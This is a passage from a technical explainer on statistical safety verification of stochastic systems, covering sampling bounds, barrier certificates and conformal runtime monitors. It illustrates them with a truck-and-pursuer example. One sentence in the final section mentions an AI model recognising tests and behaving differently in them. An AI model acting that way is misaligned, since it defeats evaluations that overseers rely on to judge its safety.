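The other is to divide the allowed chance of error among fewer estimates. If an action has only one possible next state, its probability is 1 and there is nothing to estimate. If it has two, one interval is enough because the probabilities add up to 1. The truck may also be able to drive around a group of junctions indefinitely and leave from any of them. When computing the highest probability of reaching a goal, the algorithm can merge such a group into a single state and ignore the probabilities inside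 it.

Together, these improvements reduced the number of samples by up to a factor of 100 in the team's experiments. They take almost no extra computing time and never widen the intervals, so there seems to be little reason not to use them.

Most earlier algorithms that alternate between sampling and solving used the full error allowance each time they recalculated the intervals, which makes the guarantee invalid for the reasons given in the section on sequential tests. Kueffner and colleagues list six published methods whose proofs they say are invalid because of this flaw. Only one existing method, from 2019, divided the allowance among the rounds, but a bug in its original code prevented it from doing so properly.

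Kueffner and colleagues replace the ordinary intervals with confidence sequences, which remain valid after every sample. They divide the error allowance among the state-action pairs once, at the start. The algorithm can then update its estimates continuously and concentrate on the parts of the model that matter most. It favours sampling the actions that currently seem most likely to reach the goal. In a worst-case safety analysis, the "goal" is failure, so the algorithm favours the actions that seem most dangerous.

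Their most efficient method also bounds the average value of the next state directly instead of estimating each transition probability, since solving the model requires only that average. For an action with 50 possible outcomes, the method doesn't have to divide the error allowance 50 ways.

The paper compared 20 methods on a set of standard models and scored each by the number of samples it needed relative to the best method for each model, averaged over the models. The new method scored 1.3 and a corrected version of the 2019 method scored 50. The paper's claim of 50 times fewer samples comes from these scores, although they imply a factor of about 38 between the two methods. The best version of the ordinary cycle, with Clopper-Pearson intervals and a better division of the error allowance, scored 5.9. Much of the improvement therefore doesn't require confidence sequences, and the rest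 comes from combining them with continuous updating.

All these methods need some information about what can happen. Kueffner and colleagues assume that the user knows which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. A user who doesn't know which transitions are possible must at least know a lower bound on the nonzero probabilities. The calculation behind the failure-free test then gives the number of samples needed to rule out a transition that never appears.

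Without either kind of knowledge, no number of samples can give a general guarantee over unlimited time. Kueffner and colleagues explain this with a coin that has only ever landed on tails. If the coin is tossed forever, the probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads has any chance on each toss, however small, and 0 if heads is impossible, but a finite series of tails can't distinguish the two cases.

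The algorithms also have to explore dangerous states to learn how dangerous they are. This is fine in a simulator, and perhaps on a test track with a cheap robot. An operator can't use these algorithms on a truck making real deliveries unless the data already exist. The algorithm then has to work with a fixed set of samples, and the result may be inconclusive.

### The scenario approach

The true transition probabilities may also vary from day to day. Badings illustrates this with a drone that covers 45, 50 or 55 km in half an hour, depending on whether the wind is strong, medium or weak. If each wind strength has probability 1/3, the drone covers less than 100 km in an hour with probability 1/3. On a stormy day, strong wind might have probability 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, which raises the probability of covering less than 100 km to 1/2.

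One way to deal with this is to protect against the worst possible kind of day. But this can rule out a good system because of a storm that comes once in 50 years. The alternative is to give the parameters their own probability distribution and require the system to meet its limit on most days. The scenario approach does this by sampling.

For the truck, the operator picks 299 days at random and finds the transition probabilities for each. A model checker then calculates the capture probability for each day. If the highest is 2%, the operator can be 95% confident that the capture probability is at most 2% on at least 99% of days. The arithmetic is the same as in the failure-free test, with days in place of runs.

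The method is attractive because its result does not depend on the shape of the distribution or the number of parameters. A model with 100 uncertain parameters needs no more samples than a model with one, although solving it 299 times may take much longer. Badings also covers a version that discards some of the worst samples. In the truck example, the operator can discard one unusually bad day out of 473 and still make the same claim about the remaining days, provided that they decided beforehand to discard one.

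In this claim, 2% is the limit on the truck's capture probability on a given day, 99% is the share of days on which that limit holds, and 95% is the confidence in the whole statement. On the other 1% of days, the truck might be captured every time, so its capture probability on a randomly chosen day could be as high as 0.99 × 2% + 1%, or almost 3%, which is over the operator's limit.

If the model checker finds the best policy separately for each sampled day, the result applies to a truck that can identify the day's conditions and choose its policy accordingly. If the truck follows the same policy every day, the operator must fix that policy before checking it on all the sampled days.

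## Can a mathematical certificate replace simulation?

Most of the models in the last section had a finite list of states. When the state is continuous, engineers can divide its range into boxes and treat each box as one state, or look for a certificate like the stuck truck's, a score that never rises on average. Many systems have no useful score of this kind because noise at every step will eventually push them into an unsafe state. A stochastic barrier certificate allows the score to rise slightly on average at each step, but its guarantee usually covers only a limited number of steps.

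### From a function to a probability

A stochastic barrier certificate is a function B that gives every state x a number B(x), which is never negative, such that

- B(x) is at most γ in every state where the system may start;
- B(x) is at least λ in every unsafe state;
- from any safe state x, the average value of B after one step is at most B(x) + c.

If all this holds, the probability that the system reaches an unsafe state within T steps is at most

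(γ + cT)/λ.

To see why, let W = B + c(T − t) after t steps, where c(T − t) is an allowance for the rises in B still to come. In each step B rises by at most c on average and the allowance shrinks by exactly c, so W never rises on average. Such a quantity is called a supermartingale. The gambler's capital in the section on sequential tests was another example. Ville's inequality applies here too, so the probability that W ever reaches λ is at most its starting value divided by λ. W starts at no more than γ + cT. If the system becomes unsafe within T steps, B alone is at least λ at that moment, so W is too.

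When c = 0, the bound does not depend on T, so it covers unlimited time. This was the case for the stuck truck, where γ = 0.022 and λ = 1.

### A worked example

Let x be a vehicle's sideways distance from the centre of its lane. In each step the steering halves this distance and noise disturbs it:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + noise.

The noise follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The vehicle starts within 0.1 of the centre and fails if it drifts 1 or more from the centre in either direction. We want to bound the probability that it fails within ten steps.

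Take B(x) = x². Then γ = 0.1² = 0.01 and λ = 1. The average of x² after one step is 0.25x² + 0.01, because the noise averages zero and its square averages 0.01. This is at most x² + 0.01, so c = 0.01. The bound is (0.01 + 10 × 0.01)/1, or 11%.

The true probability is below one in 10¹⁶. Over time, the distribution of x settles into a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.115, so the unsafe region is more than eight standard deviations from the center.

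Part of the gap arises because the bound adds the full c at every step, although x² rises on average only when the vehicle is close to the centre. Most of it arises because the calculation uses only the mean and standard deviation of the noise, so the 11% holds for *any* noise with those two values. Suppose the noise is usually zero but equals 1 or −1 with probability 0.5% each. Its standard deviation is also 0.1, and a vehicle that starts at the centre then fails within ten steps with probability 9.6%, so no method that uses only the mean and standard deviation could give a bound much lower than 11%.

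A function that climbs more steeply towards the unsafe region does better because the bell curve has thin tails. For B(x) = x⁴, the average after one step is 0.0625x⁴ + 0.015x² + 0.0003, which exceeds x⁴ by at most 0.00036. An exponential function does far better than x⁴.

| B(x) | γ | c | λ | Bound for 10 steps | Bound for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 11% | none |
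| x⁴ | 0.0001 | 0.00036 | 1 | 0.37% | 36% |
| e^(25x²) | 1.28 | 0.41 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 7.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁹ |

The failure-free test would need about 40 billion clean runs to support the best ten-step bound of 7.5 × 10⁻¹¹. But that bound depends on the noise following a bell curve far out in the tails, where an engineer is unlikely to have data. If the noise were the kind that occasionally jumps by 1, the true risk would be 9.6%.

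### Finding a certificate

If B is a polynomial, a computer can search for it. With λ fixed at 1, the computer looks for the coefficients that make γ + cT as small as possible. Checking that a polynomial is never negative is hard in general, but a sum of squares can't be negative. Finding a suitable sum of squares is a convex optimisation problem, which computers solve reliably. The method only works if the equations of motion are polynomial and the averages of the powers of the noise are known.

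The weakness of a polynomial certificate is the number of coefficients it needs. In the doctoral thesis *Safety verification of discrete-time stochastic systems* at Delft University of Technology, Mathiesen (2026) found that a good bound typically requires a polynomial of degree 12 or more. A polynomial of degree 12 has 91 coefficients when the state has two variables, and 125,970 when it has eight.

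Neural networks can represent more varied shapes and do not require polynomial equations. *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) surveys methods that train a network as the certificate, often together with a second network that controls the system. A learner trains the certificate and a verifier checks it. If the verifier finds states that violate the conditions, the learner retrains the certificate using those states.

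These certificates use c = 0, so they cover unlimited time. One version also requires the score to fall by at least a fixed amount, on average, at every step until the system reaches a target. The bound then covers reaching the target safely as well as avoiding danger. This is useful for the delivery truck, which could avoid capture by never leaving the depot.

### Checking a learned certificate everywhere

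Training improves a network only at the states it samples, but the conditions have to hold at every state. The verifier described by Chatterjee and colleagues checks a slightly stricter condition on a grid of points. Because there is a limit on how fast the functions can change, passing this check also covers the states between the points.

In the lane example, the average change in x² over one step is 0.01 − 0.75x², and between −1 and 1 its slope is never steeper than 1.5. With grid points 0.002 apart, every state is within 0.001 of a grid point, so the change at any state is within 0.0015 of the change at the nearest grid point. If the change is at most c − 0.0015 at every grid point, it is at most c everywhere. This takes about 1,000 points, but the same spacing in eight dimensions would take about 10²⁴.

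The third condition also involves an average over the noise, and there is no known general formula for the average output of a neural network, so the verifier has to bound it instead. Mathiesen divides the noise into ranges, bounds the network's output in each, and weights these bounds by the probability of each range. The method also divides the state space into boxes and bounds the network between two linear functions in each box. It splits boxes further where these bounds are too loose to show whether a condition holds, and drops boxes that can no longer affect the result.

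Mathiesen tested the method on three systems, using networks with three hidden layers of 128 neurons each. The first was a population model with two variables. The second was a two-variable polynomial system whose starting and unsafe regions are each split into separate pieces. The third was a car with a noisy heading that drives in a circle and must stay inside a square. The table gives the guaranteed probability of staying safe over a fixed number of steps.

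| Method | Population | Polynomial | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best sum-of-squares polynomial | 99.98% | 68.1% | failed |
| Network, grid and limit on slope | 82.5% | 79.2% | 0% |
| Network, equal boxes and linear bounds | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Network, repeatedly split boxes and linear bounds | 99.997% | 99.2% | 87.0% |

The third row uses the same kind of linear bounds as the last row and about 100,000 boxes per system, but it certifies nothing because boxes of equal size are too coarse in the places that matter. A zero in this table is therefore weak evidence that a system is unsafe. The neural method took a few hours per system, while the polynomial method took minutes on the population model. For the car, the guarantee still allows a failure probability of up to 13%, which would be far too high for the delivery truck.

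### One number per box

The check already divides the space into boxes, so Mathiesen also tried replacing the network with a single constant value for each box. The average value after one step is then a weighted sum of these constants. The weights are transition probabilities, each known only to within a range, as in an interval Markov decision process. Linear programming can find the best constants. Mathiesen proves that, as the boxes get smaller, the bound approaches the best that any barrier certificate of this type can give.

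One experiment used a two-dimensional version of the lane example, with the same amount of noise and both coordinates halving at each step. The system had to stay inside a rectangle for ten steps. With 64 boxes, the method guaranteed a 99.2% probability of safety in under a second. The polynomial method needed degree 36 and took 458 seconds to reach the same figure.

Mathiesen then placed two tiny obstacles inside the rectangle. A polynomial can't easily rise to 1 at a small obstacle and drop again just beside it, so it ends up high over much of the safe region. At degree 30, the polynomial guaranteed only a 7.5% probability of safety, and at degree 34, the computation ran out of memory on a machine with 128 gigabytes. The box method guaranteed 92.9% with 5,890 boxes. Using 24,336 boxes added less than one percentage point.

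### Certificates from data

In *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021) use neither the equations of motion nor the noise distribution. They observe one step of the system several times from each of many randomly chosen states, then fit a polynomial certificate to the results. The certificate depends on the sampled data, so the guarantee again has a confidence level, 1 − β.

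The fitted certificate needs two safety margins. The first allows for error in the averages, which now come from a limited number of draws. If the variance of B after one step is at most M, Chebyshev's inequality implies that M/(δ²β₁) draws from a state keep the error in its average within δ with probability at least 1 − β₁. Tightening the third condition by δ provides the margin.

The other margin covers the unsampled states. The scenario approach from the last section limits the share of the state space in which the fitted conditions can fail. A region that small can't extend far in every direction, so each state in it is close to one where the conditions hold. If the conditions change no faster than a rate L, called a Lipschitz constant, they can fail only by a small amount. Salamati and colleagues accept the certificate if it satisfies the conditions by at least that amount.

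Their first example is a set of three connected rooms that start at 17 to 18 °C. Failure means reaching 29 °C within 15 minutes, or three steps of the model. They used 6 million combinations of temperatures with 400 draws each, or 2.4 billion transitions. This put every state within about 0.26 degrees of one where the fitted conditions hold. With L = 1.5, the certificate needed a margin of 0.39, and it had 0.46. They concluded, with 99% confidence, that the rooms have at least an 80% chance of staying safe. A certificate computed from the known model gave 87.5%.

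Both figures are very pessimistic. It is 10 °C outside and the model contains no heating, so the rooms cool down and have practically no chance of reaching 29 °C. (Rooms that start at 17 °C drop below the paper's stated comfort zone of 17 to 29 °C in the first step, but the certificate counts only the hot end as unsafe.)

The 99% is also open to doubt. Salamati and colleagues estimated L from data, so it is not a proven limit, and their published certificate is steeper than their estimate. The certificate rises by about 2.6 per degree where one room is at 29 °C and the others are at 17 °C. Using 2.6 for L would increase the required margin to 0.68, above the available 0.46.

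The proof also has a gap. It applies Chebyshev's inequality to one state at a time, but the conclusion requires all 6 million averages to be accurate at once, for a function fitted to those same draws. The gap probably matters little here, because δ is about 14 times the standard error of each average, but the stated confidence level does not account for it.

The number of samples also grows exponentially with the number of variables. Getting within the same 0.26 degrees for six rooms instead of three would take trillions of sampled states.

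Knowing the equations of motion helps a great deal. Mathiesen assumes that only the noise distribution is unknown, as Wu and colleagues do in the work described in the first section. The method requires the rise in B to stay below its permitted limit by a small margin for every sampled noise value. The scenario approach then limits the share of future noise values that could break this rule (to 0.5% in the experiments), and the margin covers the worst effect those values could have.

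For a vehicle in a crosswind, this method guaranteed at least a 60.6% probability of staying safe over ten steps with 18 regions, and at least 99.5% with 150, at a confidence level of 1 − 10⁻⁹. As with the Okamoto bound, the number of samples required grows slowly with confidence, so this level requires less than five times as many samples as 99% confidence. Under Chebyshev's inequality, it would require ten million times as many.

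### Compared with sampling

Sampling is usually much better than a certificate for estimating how often a system fails from typical starting states over a short period. In another example, Salamati and colleagues designed a heating controller for a single room and certified it for 60 steps, or five hours. With over a trillion sampled transitions, they could guarantee 80% safety at 95% confidence. They also ran the controller 10,000 times, and it never failed. By the failure-free test, those runs, which contain only 600,000 transitions, show with the same confidence that it fails at most 0.03% of the time.

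The difference is larger in high dimensions. Mathiesen's hardest test was a quadcopter model with eight variables. Simulation put its probability of staying safe for ten steps at about 95%. The box method guaranteed at least 50% with 65,536 boxes, which divides each variable's range into only four parts, and 56% with 128,000 boxes after about 11 hours of computation. The polynomial method guaranteed nothing. If 1,000 simulated flights produced 50 failures, they would show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most about 6.3%, however many variables the model had. These results support Mathiesen's statement that the practical use of formal verification on real systems "remains severely limited".

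Certificates are still worth the effort when the claim has to cover every starting state. Suppose the delivery truck can leave from 100 loading bays, and the pursuer always catches it from one of them, but it is always safe from the other 99. Its average failure probability is 1%, so it would meet the 2% limit in a simulation that picks bays at random. No certificate could support a 2% limit, because γ has to cover the worst bay. An operator could simulate each bay separately, but not each point in a continuous range of positions.

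Long periods are another good reason to use a certificate. In the lane example, the exponential certificate still gives a bound of 0.6% after a billion steps, and extending the period only requires changing T. Supporting the same bound by simulation would take about 500 clean runs of a billion steps each.

A certificate can also show which actions are safe. Mathiesen used one to find permitted directions for a simplified car in a square, after learning the car's motion from data. The method removed the most dangerous directions in each box until any choice among the rest had at least a 99% probability of keeping the car inside the square for 100 steps. The car's controller can choose freely among the remaining directions, for example to save time. The method kept 39.5% of the directions with 500 data points and 49.5% with 1,500.

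A mathematical certificate has no sampling error because it uses no samples, but its proof applies only to the equations the software received. Mathiesen took a population model from an earlier paper that had reported it as safe, but with the parameters printed in that paper, the population grows without limit. Mathiesen traced the safe result to a mismatch between the paper's equation and its code.

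## Can safety be predicted with a guarantee while the system is running?

Suppose the truck has passed its tests with a capture probability of 2%. In 90% of deliveries, the pursuer never finds the trail and the truck arrives safely. In the other 10%, the pursuer finds the trail and has a 20% chance of catching the truck. Now the truck is halfway to its destination, and the pursuer has found the trail and is close behind. The 2% is still correct as an average over deliveries, but the risk for this delivery is 20%, and the dispatcher may want to call the truck back.

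The methods so far support claims made before a run starts. Run-time verification uses the part of a run already observed to judge the rest. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a simulated system that must stay within a certain range between time steps 150 and 250. Before a run, we can only say that the system will do so with probability 0.5. After 100 steps, a neural network can predict how that particular run will continue and give a much more definite answer. Because the network can be wrong, the paper uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to calculate a margin for its errors.

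### Measuring the distance from failure

The margin requires a number that measures how close a run comes to failing. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for stating requirements on quantities that change over time, such as "for the next ten minutes, the gap to the pursuer is always at least 100 metres". Each requirement has a robustness value, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it violates it. In this example, the robustness is the smallest gap during the ten minutes minus 100 metres. If the smallest gap is 340 metres, the robustness is 240, and if it is 60 metres, the robustness is −40. When two requirements must both hold, their combined robustness is the smaller of the two values.

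### Conformal prediction step by step

Suppose the operator wants to check each delivery ten minutes after departure.

1. Train a model on past runs to predict the rest of a delivery from its first ten minutes.
2. Take 99 new runs, called calibration runs. For each, let the model predict the rest from the first ten minutes, and subtract the actual robustness from the predicted robustness. The result is the run's score, and a high score means the prediction was too optimistic.
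3. Sort the 99 scores and use the 95th smallest as the margin.
4. In a new delivery, predict the robustness after ten minutes. If it exceeds the margin, clear the delivery as safe.

With a margin of 150 metres, the monitor clears a delivery with a predicted robustness of 200 metres but not one with 120 metres. When the monitor does not clear a delivery, the prediction leaves too little room for error, but the truck may still escape the pursuer.

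To prove the guarantee, we rank the new run's score together with the 99 calibration scores. If nothing distinguishes the new run from the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the lowest 95 with probability 95%. When it is, it is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration score, which is the margin, so the actual robustness is at least the predicted robustness minus the margin. In general, for k calibration runs and an allowed error probability δ, the margin is the calibration score with rank (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

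The argument requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent runs of the same system under the same conditions are exchangeable. Nothing else about the system matters, and the prediction model can be any neural network. A poor model produces large scores and a wide margin, so the monitor rarely declares a run safe, but the guarantee still holds. The same steps can bound any other number a run produces, including an agent's reward.

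The rank cannot exceed the number of calibration runs, so the method needs at least (1 − δ)/δ of them. That is 19 runs for δ = 5%, 99 for 1%, and 999,999 for one in a million. Conformal prediction therefore still needs a very large number of runs when failures must be rare.

### Tests on an aircraft and a car

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 manoeuvring to avoid hitting the ground. After 2.3 seconds, the monitor predicted whether the aircraft would stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. They used 1,520 runs to train the prediction model, 5,680 for calibration and 100 for testing, with δ = 5%. The actual robustness was within the margin in 96 of the 100 test runs, and no run that the monitor declared safe went on to violate the requirement.

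An indirect version puts a margin on the predicted altitude at each of the 200 steps and then works out the worst case. This can show when trouble is likely to occur, but it divides the 5% among 200 margins, so each gets 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. Even with 5,680 runs, each margin was the largest error seen at that step, and the monitor was more cautious than the direct version.

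The other test used a driving simulator and two neural networks that steer a car through a long left turn. Each controller had 700 training runs, 200 calibration runs and 100 test runs. One requirement was to stay near the centre of the lane after the first ten seconds. The actual robustness was within the margin in 95 of 100 runs for each controller. The other requirement was to return promptly after drifting, and the counts were 98 and 92. A monitor with exactly 95% coverage would score 92 or lower about 13% of the time, so the 92 is not surprising. Across the four pairings of controller and requirement, the monitor wrongly cleared four runs out of 400.

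### What the 95% refers to

The 95% guarantee limits wrong clearances to 5% of *all* runs, not 5% of cleared deliveries. If the monitor clears only one delivery in ten, half of the cleared deliveries could end in capture. The same limitation applied to the certified trucks in the first section.

The guarantee can also be too weak to be useful. The pursuer catches the truck in 2% of deliveries, so a monitor that cleared every delivery would be wrong only 2% of the time. An operator who wants the monitor to catch dangerous deliveries must set δ well below the failure rate. Setting δ to 0.2% takes at least 499 calibration runs.

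The 95% is also an average over calibration sets. An operator usually calibrates once and keeps the margin, as Lindemann and colleagues did in their tests, and some sets of runs give a margin that is too small. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a survey by Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), explains that the share of new runs a given margin covers follows a beta distribution if the scores are continuous. For 99 calibration runs, its parameters are 95 and 5, so the operator has about a 44% chance of getting a margin that covers less than 95% of new runs, and a 2.5% chance of getting one that covers less than 90%.

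An operator can get a guarantee for the margin actually in use by choosing a higher-ranked score. The 98th smallest of 99 scores covers at least 95% of new runs with 95% confidence, by the same binomial calculation as in the Clopper-Pearson bound. This kind of guarantee requires at least 59 calibration runs. The survey's simplest formula for it uses Hoeffding's inequality and requires more than 600.

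A higher rank does not make the guarantee hold in every situation. Suppose 10% of deliveries take place in fog, and the margin covers 99% of clear-weather deliveries but only 59% of foggy ones. The average is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%, which is the guaranteed rate. But a dispatcher who sees fog can't rely on that average, because the margin fails for 41% of foggy deliveries.

No method can guarantee 95% for every possible input without further assumptions, according to the survey. A camera image, for example, almost never repeats exactly, so no calibration run shows how large the errors are for that image. When there are only a few situations, the operator can calibrate separately for each, using one set of runs for fog and another for clear weather. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2020) does something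 similar for claims made in advance. The method divides the range of a model's parameters into regions and computes a conformal interval for the robustness in each. If the interval contains zero, the method splits the region and tries again. With many parameters, simple splitting produces too many regions, so the method also uses a statistical model to choose where to split.

Another option is to widen the margin wherever the prediction model is expected to do badly. This often helps in practice, but the guarantee still holds only on average.

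### Checking the whole run

Lindemann and colleagues made one prediction per run, at a fixed time. A monitor that checks continuously has many chances to be wrong, like an operator who recomputes an ordinary confidence interval after every simulation. To cover the whole run, engineers can score each calibration run by its largest prediction error. The resulting margin holds throughout a new run with the stated probability, but it is much wider than a margin for a single fixed time.

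Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, tested a monitor that uses only images to determine whether a vehicle has met a requirement over the last few time steps. The uncertainty therefore comes from perception, not from predicting the future. They converted recorded Waymo driving data into overhead images and used 1,066 scenarios for calibration and 567 for testing, each 8.8 seconds long. The guaranteed coverage was 90%.

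They compared a direct monitor, which estimates the worst value over the period, with a step-by-step monitor, which estimates the value at each moment and combines the results. The table shows one safety-critical requirement, which the vehicle met at 96% of moments.

| Guarantee | Monitor | Moments certified safe | Unsafe moments certified safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random moment | Direct | 85.0% | 31.9% |
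| One random moment | Step-by-step | 71.9% | 10.4% |
| Whole run | Direct | 52.0% | 0% |
| Whole run | Step-by-step | 46.1% | 0% |

With the random-moment guarantee, 98.5% of the direct monitor's certificates were correct, yet it certified almost a third of the unsafe moments. These are the errors that matter most in a safety monitor, but they hardly affected the average because only 4% of moments were unsafe.

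The whole-run guarantee eliminated false certificates in this test but left about half of all moments uncertified. For a requirement that the vehicle met at 62% of moments, the whole-run monitors certified only 3% to 4%, so they would raise the alarm almost constantly.

How the monitor handles time also affects the margin. In a simulated pedestrian crossing with a requirement covering 17 time steps, the direct monitor had a random-moment margin of 0.56, the step-by-step monitor had 2.25, and a baseline that divided the error allowance among the steps had 6.68. But when the requirement covered two steps, the step-by-step monitor had the smallest margin, because current values are easier to estimate than the worst value over a period.

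### When new runs differ from the calibration runs

Calibration runs often come from a simulator, and even real ones may come from a different season. In either case, the new run is not exchangeable with them. Engineers can monitor whether assumptions such as exchangeability still hold. They can also widen the margin to allow for a limited difference between the calibration runs and the new one.

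*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) widens the margin so that it is valid for every distribution of runs within a chosen distance of the calibration distribution. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. With 99 calibration runs and δ = 5%, allowing for a distance of 2% changes the margin from the 95th smallest score to the 97th. A distance of 4% requires the largest score, and for any larger distance there is no finite margin.

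More calibration runs would help only slightly, because the distance must stay below δ. With a shift of 5%, 5% of deliveries could be of a new kind that the model always gets badly wrong, and these alone would use up the whole error allowance.

Everyday changes can easily exceed this limit. If the share of foggy deliveries rises from 10% to 15%, the total variation distance is already 5%. In the fog example, coverage would fall only from 95% to 93%, but the robust method must allow for the worst change of that size.

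Small changes can also add up over a run. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues use an example in which the noise in an aircraft's altitude has a standard deviation of 3 feet during calibration and 3.5 feet in operation. The total variation distance between the two distributions is about 7% for a single reading and about 74% for a run of 106 independent readings. The distribution of scores cannot shift by more than the distribution of runs, and often shifts by much less, so a bound on the shift in scores is more useful, although someone has to find it.

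The main difficulty with the robust method is bounding the shift. Measuring the shift takes runs from the deployed system, and estimating one probability to within two percentage points can take about 2,400 of them. An operator with just 19 such runs could calibrate on them directly for δ = 5%, without a bound on the shift. The robust method is therefore most relevant before deployment, when the size of the shift is a matter of judgement. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to drone swarms and notes that the bound is often not known exactly beforehand. The paper treats the bound as an adjustable parameter, as engineers do in robust control, so the reliability of the 95% guarantee depends on the value chosen.

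If only the mix of conditions changes, reweighting the calibration runs is less wasteful. When fog becomes 1.5 times as common, each foggy calibration run counts 1.5 times as much as before, and each clear one slightly less. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates these weights from training data and a limited amount of deployment data. The method assumes that deliveries in fog still go as they did before. Its guarantee also requires correct weights, and the estimates may be wrong.

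Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about how conditions change. It widens the margin whenever a prediction error exceeds it and narrows it slightly otherwise. Coverage approaches 95% over a long period, but it can be much lower in any particular week. The method also requires the true outcome after each prediction.

A monitor can itself cause a distribution shift. The controller in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) switches to a safety override when the worst-case robustness is negative. The override changes the rest of the run, so later checks may face situations that never occurred in calibration runs without an override.

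### A safety probability for the current state

A monitor can also look up the risk in a table prepared in advance. In *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2023), Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues build a finite model of the system and use probabilistic model checking to find, for each state, the lowest probability of staying safe for a fixed number of steps. While the system runs, a state estimator assigns a probability to each state the system could be in, and the monitor averages the table's values using these probabilities as weights. If the pursuer is two blocks behind with probability 70% and one block behind with probability 30%, and the table gives safety probabilities of 99% and 90% for those states, the monitor reports 96.3%.

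Cleaveland and colleagues call such a monitor conservative if, for each safety probability it reports, the system stays safe at least that often. For example, the system must stay safe after at least 90% of the moments when the monitor reports 90%. This is closer to what a dispatcher wants than a single average over all runs, although moments with the same report may still differ in risk.

Their proof needs a model that never overstates safety in any state, and a state estimator whose probabilities match the actual frequencies. It also assumes that, once the true state is known, the monitor's report adds no information about safety. They can make the model of the system's movement conservative by including every possible transition between regions. But they estimate perception errors from simulations, which show average behaviour, and they acknowledge that they cannot formally prove that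 the complete model is conservative.

They tested the monitor on two water tanks that share one supply and must neither overflow nor run dry. Model checking all 51,005 starting conditions took about 24 hours on a large server. Of 500 simulated trials of 50 steps each, 74 ended in failure. On average, the reported probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.25 percentage points. Each report covered only the next ten steps, so most moments were safe even in the trials that failed, and this average reveals little about accuracy just before a failure. More relevantly, a randomly chosen safe moment received a higher safety probability than a randomly chosen unsafe one about 87% of the time. Giving the monitor the true water levels would hardly have improved this figure.

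### A likelihood ratio as confidence

Some requirements have no deadline, such as "the truck eventually arrives". While the truck is still driving, nothing observed so far can prove whether it will arrive. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) proposes a monitor that nevertheless gives a true-or-false verdict with a confidence score. The method assumes that the system is an unknown Markov chain with finitely many states, that the monitor can observe the current state, and that every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min, a known value.

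The monitor bases its verdict on the simplest explanation of the run, which is that the system contains only the states and transitions seen so far. If the truck keeps circling a roundabout, the verdict is that it will never arrive. The score compares how probable the observed run is under this explanation with how probable it could be in any system where the verdict might be wrong. It equals

(1/(1 − p_min))ᵐ,

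where m is the number of times the run has left the least-visited state in the loop. With p_min = 1%, the score reaches 20 after 299 laps of the roundabout. The arithmetic is the same as in the failure-free test.

However, the score of 20 does not mean that the verdict is wrong at most 5% of the time. Suppose the route has 50 roundabouts, and the truck has a 1% chance of leaving on each lap. The chance that it completes 299 laps of any given roundabout is just under 5%, but the chance that it does so at one or more of the 50 is about 92%. If it does, the monitor will report with a score of at least 20 that the truck will never arrive, even though it is certain to arrive eventually.

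Fischer proves that the verdict eventually becomes correct and that the score then grows without limit, but a user cannot tell from the score whether the verdict has become correct yet. Fischer chose a likelihood ratio because a probability of being correct would require a prior distribution over possible systems, which makes little sense for a system that someone designed. The score also depends entirely on p_min. Without a known minimum, the score would stay at 1 no matter how many laps the truck completed, just as no finite series of tails can rule out heads.

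## Which broken assumptions void the guarantee?

Like Fischer's score, every method described so far depends on assumptions. A confidence level covers only the risk of an unlucky sample. If a simulator leaves out ambushes at the depot, even a 99.9% interval will miss the true capture probability in almost every repetition. The table compares the assumptions each group of methods needs.

| Assumption | Sampling whole runs | Model checking | Models estimated from data | Certificates | Conformal monitors |
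|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful simulator or model | for simulated runs | yes | yes, for its states | yes, unless fitted to real data | for simulated calibration runs |
| Independent runs | yes | no | yes, for observed transitions | only if fitted to data | exchangeable runs |
| Unchanging input distribution | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, or a known limit on the change |
| Markov property | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
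| Bounded horizon | yes | no | no | only if the score may rise | yes |
| Known structural constants | a maximum, for averages only | no | possible transitions or a minimum probability | often a limit on slopes | no |
| Property that captures the real hazard | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Importance splitting is an exception in the first column, because its saved states must contain everything that affects what happens next.

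No method can check whether the property covers the real hazard. The certificate for three connected rooms, for example, treated only overheating as unsafe, so it would remain valid if the rooms froze. Likewise, a truck that hits a pedestrian while escaping its pursuer counts as safe if the property rules out only capture. The input distribution can also change in ways that are hard to notice, for instance if an AI model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

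### How simulator error adds up

We can calculate how much simulator error might change the result. Let η be the largest total variation distance between the simulator's next-step distribution and the real one, over all states and actions. Over T steps, the simulated and real failure probabilities can differ by up to about Tη. With η = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 10 percentage points, so if the simulated capture probability is 1%, the real one could be 11%.

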